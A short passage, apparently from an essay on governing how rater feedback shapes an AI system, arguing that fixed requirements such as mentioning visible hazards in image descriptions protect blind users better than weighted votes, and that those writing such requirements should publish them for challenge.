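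For the most serious harms, a fixed requirement may protect people better than extra votes. The developer could require image descriptions to mention visible hazards, whatever most raters prefer. Blind users would then be protected even if only three of them took part, and nobody could gain extra influence by pretending to be blind. But a cap on raters would not limit the influence of the people who write the requirements, so those people should publish the requirements and let affected users challenge them.
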